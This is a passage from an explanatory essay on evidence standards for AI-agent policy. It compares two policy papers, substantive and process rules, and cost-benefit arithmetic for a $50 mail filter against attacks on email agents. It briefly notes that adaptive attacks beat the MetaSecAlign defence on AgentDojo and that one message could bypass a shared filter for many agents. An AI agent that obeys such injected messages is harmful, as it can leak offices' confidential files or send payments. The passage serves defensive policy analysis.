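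*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, takes the more cautious position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit themselves heavily. Bommasani later defined rigorous evidence as evidence produced by transparent, replicable and sound methods. Much of the long-term evidence on agents would not meet that definition today, because outsiders can't replicate OpenAI's five months of monitoring or read the security centre's logs. Bommasani proposes that AI researchers learn from the UN's climate panel, which uses fixed terms for levels of likelihood and records disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

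*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch. Treated as independent trials, those nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 28% per launch.

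Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify delaying a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because those duties produce the missing evidence. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU required developers to report on how their systems performed after release.

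They also criticise the 2024 article because five of its authors had business affiliations that it didn't disclose. This is a fair complaint and a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests, since Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though they left the role of regulators vague. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which aims to summarise points of agreement among researchers, also supports reporting systems that generate evidence from leading developers.

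The case against early substantive rules is strongest when a rule would name a particular control. Woods and Seymour conclude that such mandates are unlikely to reduce risk, because results depend heavily on how an organisation implements the control. For example, a law requiring companies to fix every software weakness within a set number of days would waste much of their effort, since attackers never exploit about 95% of known weaknesses. American agencies instead paid for public catalogues of weaknesses, including a list of those attackers were already exploiting, so companies could decide what to fix first.

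Something similar could easily have happened with agents. Suppose a law in early 2025 had required every email agent to use a defence that kept attack success on AgentDojo below 5%. MetaSecAlign would have passed, but adaptive attackers later beat it almost every time. Offices would have had to keep paying for a defence that attackers could beat, and might have had less money for one that worked better.

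Process rules can be badly designed too, and Casper and colleagues are a little quick to dismiss their costs. Europe's six-month minimum for keeping logs, for example, may be too short, but a government can lengthen it without making anyone rebuild their agents. Present evidence supports requiring logs, incident reports and exposure figures much more strongly than it supports requiring any particular filter.

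### When a $50 control pays for itself

An office doesn't need to know its exact incident rate to make a sensible decision. It only needs to know whether the rate is above the level at which a control pays for itself. If a control costs c per agent-month and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, it pays on average when the monthly probability of an incident, p, satisfies

p > c / (r × L)

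Suppose a mail filter costs $50 per agent-month and halves the risk of a $200,000 loss. The filter breaks even if, without it, incidents would occur at a rate of 50 / (0.5 × 200,000), or 0.05% per agent-month, which is one per 2,000 agent-months.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agent-months without an incident and wants to save the $50. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, six times the break-even rate. At 0.3%, the filter would prevent an average loss of $300 per agent-month. The company therefore can't conclude from its clean record that the filter is a waste of money.

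It doesn't show that the filter is worth buying either. If the true rate is 0.01%, the filter prevents an average loss of only $10 per agent-month, and the company loses $40. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to track records gives a chance of about 0.1% of an incident in the next agent-month, which would make the filter worth $100. But that formula assumes at the outset that every possible rate is equally likely, and a company with good reason to expect a low rate could reasonably estimate a lower chance.

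The answer also depends on how well the filter works, which may be as uncertain as the incident rate.

| Share of risk the filter removes | Break-even monthly rate | Clean agent-months needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 25% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 600 |

After 1,000 agent-months without an incident, the company can reject the filter only if it removes about 8% of the risk or less. If a seller claims a 50% reduction based on a fixed set of test attacks, the actual reduction may be closer to the one in the last row once attackers adapt.

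Average losses also don't show the worst case. If a shared weakness exposed 1,000 agents at once, and each caused a separate $200,000 loss, the total would be $200 million. A company might survive one such incident a year but not a thousand in a day, even if the average loss per agent were the same. It could sensibly pay more than the break-even price for a control that prevents such an event. That would favour a fixed limit on what each agent can do over a shared filter that one message might bypass for all 1,000 agents.

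### Reversibility, review dates and further study

A wrong decision matters less if the office can reverse it. If an office with one agent buys a filter it doesn't need, it wastes $600 over a year and can then cancel. If it lets the agent send out confidential files and they leak, it can't get them back. For the same reason, a monthly subscription to an unproven filter is less risky than a five-year contract, which commits the office to paying for the filter even if it fails against attacks that nobody has written yet.

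Because the evidence is likely to change, each decision needs a review date. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents buys the filter and wants to drop it if company records show that it costs more than it saves. If the company assumes that the filter halves the risk, it would have to rule out a monthly rate above 0.025% with the filter running. That takes 12,000 agent-months without an incident, or one year. If incidents take three months on average to discover, the company would need about 15 months. These figures also assume that the agents fail independently and that the rate stays constant.

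A new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a published attack on the filter should prompt an earlier review, because each can make the old record much less relevant. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw an agent's access. For a small office, this might realistically mean checking permissions every quarter and whenever the supplier announces a new model.

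More research is worth paying for only if it could change what somebody does. A single office would be foolish to spend thousands of dollars to find out whether to buy a $600 filter. Near the break-even rate, about 0.6% of one-agent offices would have an incident in a year, and a trial would need about 7,800 offices in each group to detect a halving of that rate. The filters alone would cost about $4.7 million. But if 100,000 offices were each about to buy the filter, they would spend $60 million a year on it, so an insurer or a government could have good reason to fund the trial.

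Low certainty doesn't always make a question worth studying. Hardly any result would persuade a sensible office to give its agent access it doesn't need, so a large trial of that part of least privilege wouldn't be worth the money. A study of human approval would be more useful, because the answer could change what offices do and a first test is cheap. An office could send its staff 20 harmless fake payment requests over several months, mixed in with the real ones. If staff approved 18 of them, the office should stop relying on their approval and set a limit on what the agent can pay.
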